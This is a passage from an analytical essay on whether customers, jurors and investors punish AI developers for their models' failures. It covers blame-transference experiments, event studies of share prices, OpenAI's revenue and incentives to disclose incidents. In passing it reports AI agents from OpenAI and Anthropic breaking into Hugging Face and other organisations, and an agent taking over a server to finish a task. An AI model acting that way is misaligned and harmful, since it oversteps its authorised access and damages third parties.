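If the company should have absorbed all of the AI's fault, some of that fault shifted to the victim or user in 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. The figure falls to 27% if it is fair to divide the AI's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their original shares. The lower figure is safer to quote, because jurors told to leave one party out would naturally rescale the other shares. Even 27% may be too high, because some jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons, and Nguyen and colleagues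 had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still included to rule this out.

Under contributory negligence, a rule that bars compensation to anyone even slightly at fault, a victim who is assigned even 1% of the blame can lose the entire award. The experiment did not test how jurors would divide fault between an operator and a separate developer, because the two were one company in its stories.

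### One algorithm's failure and the others

A safer model would lose its market advantage if people blamed all AI models for one model's failure, and experiments suggest that people are prone to do this. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. In the first, participants read a news story in which either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

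The two groups' average ratings differed by 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36). If you picked a participant at random from each group, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The effect was almost the same size in a nationally representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In most of the other main studies, d was between about 0.3 and 0.65.

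Participants seemed to generalise because they thought algorithms were alike. When Longoni and colleagues told them that different states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap between algorithms and people disappeared. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. Human supervision also reduced the machine's blame in Awad and colleagues' experiments, so adding a supervisor can protect an AI product's reputation in both ways, even if the supervisor catches no mistakes.

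In a follow-up study, Longoni and colleagues described the same failure as the fault of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated another algorithm's chance of failing at 5.14, another person's at 4.46 and another brand's at 4.21. News reports that name the developer and the model might therefore spread less blame to other developers' systems than reports about "an AI". This is a guess, because participants thought people had made the brand's decisions, and AI brands may not work the same way.

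Generalising from one AI system's failure to another system is sometimes correct, because two states might buy the same algorithm or two coding tools might run the same language model. People go wrong when they treat all AI systems as equally implicated.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) only partly supports the earlier finding. In its two studies, an AI or human assistant deliberately installs malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first, with about 720 participants, a chatbot's misconduct made people think worse of chatbot assistants in general, and a human's made them think worse of human assistants, with no significant difference between the two effects. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name and people judged all AIs or all humans. Only the AI's misconduct affected opinions of the whole group.

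The first study conflicts with Longoni and colleagues' main finding, perhaps because sabotage is a different kind of failure from a miscalculation. The first study also has a better control, since some participants read about an assistant that did nothing wrong. Longoni and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's failure with a person's, so part of their gap could reflect a lower opinion of algorithms that people already held. But telling participants that algorithms differ shouldn't have removed a gap of that kind, so the fact that it did supports Longoni and colleagues' explanation. The second study's comparison is somewhat uneven, because everyone knows many people and few will think worse of people in general because of one employee.

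### From blame to use

Opinions about blame matter for selection only if they affect what people use. Longoni and colleagues found that participants who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for a public benefit handled by a different algorithm than participants who had read about a person's failure were to apply for one handled by a person. The effects ranged from d = 0.27 to 0.55. Participants only stated their intentions, and someone who needs disability benefits might well apply anyway.

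Experiments in which people choose whether to rely on advice come closer to measuring behaviour. Longoni and colleagues summarise earlier work showing that after seeing bad advice, people reduce their reliance on an algorithm more than on a human, unless the algorithm can learn. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes another study that found a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. So c is probably above zero, but part of the reaction affects systems that did not fail.

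Customers may also react to the wrong failures. Experiments described in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people expect AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do, so they infer too much when an AI fails at something easy for a person. A chatbot that recommends glue on pizza looks hopeless, while an agent that takes over a server to finish a difficult task may look impressive. If customers judge models this way, their choices will select against embarrassing mistakes much more than against dangerous ones.

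Whether people blame the software or the staff also matters to companies. According to Longoni and colleagues, earlier research on brand scandals found that brands lost less value when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. An operator could therefore protect its name by blaming the AI. Amazon did the opposite over Kiro, but it also sells Kiro, so it may have had a reason to protect the product's reputation.

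### What share prices can show

Investors' reactions are easier to measure because share prices change as soon as news breaks. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return one would have expected without it. In the standard version, set out in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the difference is the abnormal return:

AR = R − α − βRₘ

R is the share's return that day and Rₘ is the market's. The constants α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market, and researchers estimate them from about a year of earlier prices. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1%. The share should fall by 1.2%, so if it falls by 4.2%, the abnormal return is −3%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days and average them across companies. *Stock price reaction to power outages following extreme weather events* (2022), for instance,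 used a window from two trading days before a Texas power outage to two after, and found a significant fall for the affected companies.

Economists have disagreed about whether investors punish a company even when it formally admits that its product is at fault. In a 1985 study of drug and car recalls, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall, and that competitors' shares fell too. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls. After correcting errors in the data, they found little evidence of significant losses for either the recalling company or its competitors. If they are right, even perfect attribution of defects may have little effect on a carmaker's share price.

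Research on financial misconduct suggests that the damage to a company's reputation depends on whom it harmed. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found in 2017 that British firms penalised by regulators for harming customers or investors lost almost nine times as much market value as they paid in penalties. Firms that had harmed third parties suffered no such loss. Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into were third parties in this sense. An AI developer's customers may disapprove of such attacks and still expect good service from it.

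There is little comparable work on AI incidents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applied the method to news about what AI agents can do, including an Anthropic announcement in January 2026. The clearest reaction came around 24 February, when share prices fell most for companies whose revenue the technology threatened. Trading volume was about double the expected level for service vendors, but also for the control companies, so something besides the AI news may have moved the market. The study's result, which it presents as exploratory, suggests that investors distinguish between companies when they react to AI news. It doesn't show how they react when an AI system causes harm.

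The most famous share price fall after an AI error is hard to interpret. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a false claim about a space telescope, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 7% in a day, losing about $100 billion in value. The error was trivial, but Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before. Investors probably feared that Google would lose the search market and took the mistake as a sign that it was behind.

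Most AI incidents are too small for this method. If an incident costs a $2 trillion company $10 billion, its shares should fall by 0.5%. If abnormal returns on an ordinary day have a standard deviation of 1.5%, one such fall could not be distinguished from ordinary variation, and researchers would need about 36 similar incidents for the average fall to reach two standard errors. The $243 million verdict against Tesla was only about 0.02% of the company's value at the time. Finding no effect in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that investors don't care.

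A better test would be to look at share prices on days when a company changed its explanation of the same incident. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved from blaming mainly the circumstances to blaming their models as well. A fall in their shares on those days would have suggested that investors care about the cause. But neither company's shares were publicly traded that summer, and the share prices of their large shareholders, such as Microsoft and Amazon, depend on too many other things.

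### OpenAI's revenue after the attack

OpenAI's revenue apparently grew quickly after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Business Times reported in mid-August 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February.

The revenue figures are somewhat doubtful. The reported rise from 40 to 70 is a 75% increase in under seven weeks, and at that pace revenue would grow more than seventyfold in a year. More likely, the two reports used different definitions, or the first figure was already out of date or well below the true total.

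Even if both are accurate, several other things happened at the same time:

- OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which gave customers a new reason to buy.
- Businesses with long contracts couldn't leave within weeks, and contracts signed before July may have started to bring in money.
- Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on 30 July, so customers who wanted a developer without such incidents had fewer alternatives.
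- Demand for AI was growing quickly anyway.

The figures are consistent with a substantial penalty. If the attack cut revenue by 10%, OpenAI would have reached about $78 billion without it, and an outsider would still have seen only rapid growth. The figures are evidence against the idea that OpenAI lost so many customers that it shrank. OpenAI also publicly accepted that its models had misbehaved, so misplaced blame can't fully explain a weak reaction.

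Customers' spending would be better evidence. Some services let businesses send requests to models from many developers and switch between them easily. Researchers could compare how the same businesses divided their requests before and after an incident to see whether the implicated developer lost share. They would still have to allow for new releases and price changes, but general growth in demand would no longer hide such a loss.

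### The cost of looking for failures

A developer that searches for failures and publishes them will have more failures on record than one that doesn't. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents a year. One investigates thoroughly and reports eight, while the other reports only the two that victims discovered. A customer who counts reports will think the first developer is four times as dangerous, although the two are equally safe and the first is more likely to fix what it found.

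Incident counts are more informative when developers also publish how many transcripts they searched. Anthropic found four incidents after searching about 481 million transcripts. A developer that searched only 1,000 and found none would have shown very little, but anyone comparing only the counts would prefer that developer. Incidents per transcript aren't directly comparable either, because developers give their models different opportunities to cause harm. But publishing the size of the search at least lets customers see which developers have looked for incidents.

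If customers respond to one developer's disclosure by trusting every AI company less, the honest developer loses no market share to its rivals. But the rivals also lose business, which gives them a reason to discourage disclosure. If customers blame only the developer that disclosed, that developer bears the whole loss.

Disclosure can also benefit a company. Some analysts read Anthropic's disclosure as marketing, since a report that a model broke into real companies also advertises how well it can hack. That reading is plausible for the July announcement, in which Anthropic presented it as encouraging that the research model stopped on its own. It fits the September assessment less well, because Anthropic reported there that the model rarely stopped in reruns and admitted a mistake in training Mythos 5. These admissions don't make the product look better, though they may make the company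 look more honest.

Staying silent is also risky for a developer, because a regulator or victim may reveal the incident later, as California claims to have done with OpenAI. If concealed incidents often come to light and then cost more than an early report would have, even a developer that cares only about profit can have reason to disclose. This reason probably doesn't extend to failures that leave no obvious victim, since nobody outside the company is likely to find them.

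### Whether business buyers compare records

Businesses could respond more carefully than the public, because they often make large purchases and can run their own tests. It is unclear whether many compare incident records when choosing a model, and good public evidence is hard to find.

Buyers would struggle to compare models on their records, because incident reports can leave out the model or its configuration, and hardly any give the number of tasks a model completed without trouble. A buyer may therefore reasonably ignore the records and choose on price and ability. This means a low c among business buyers could reflect poor information more than indifference. One could test this by giving some buyers failure rates from controlled reruns, alongside the usual prices and benchmark scores, and seeing whether they choose different models.
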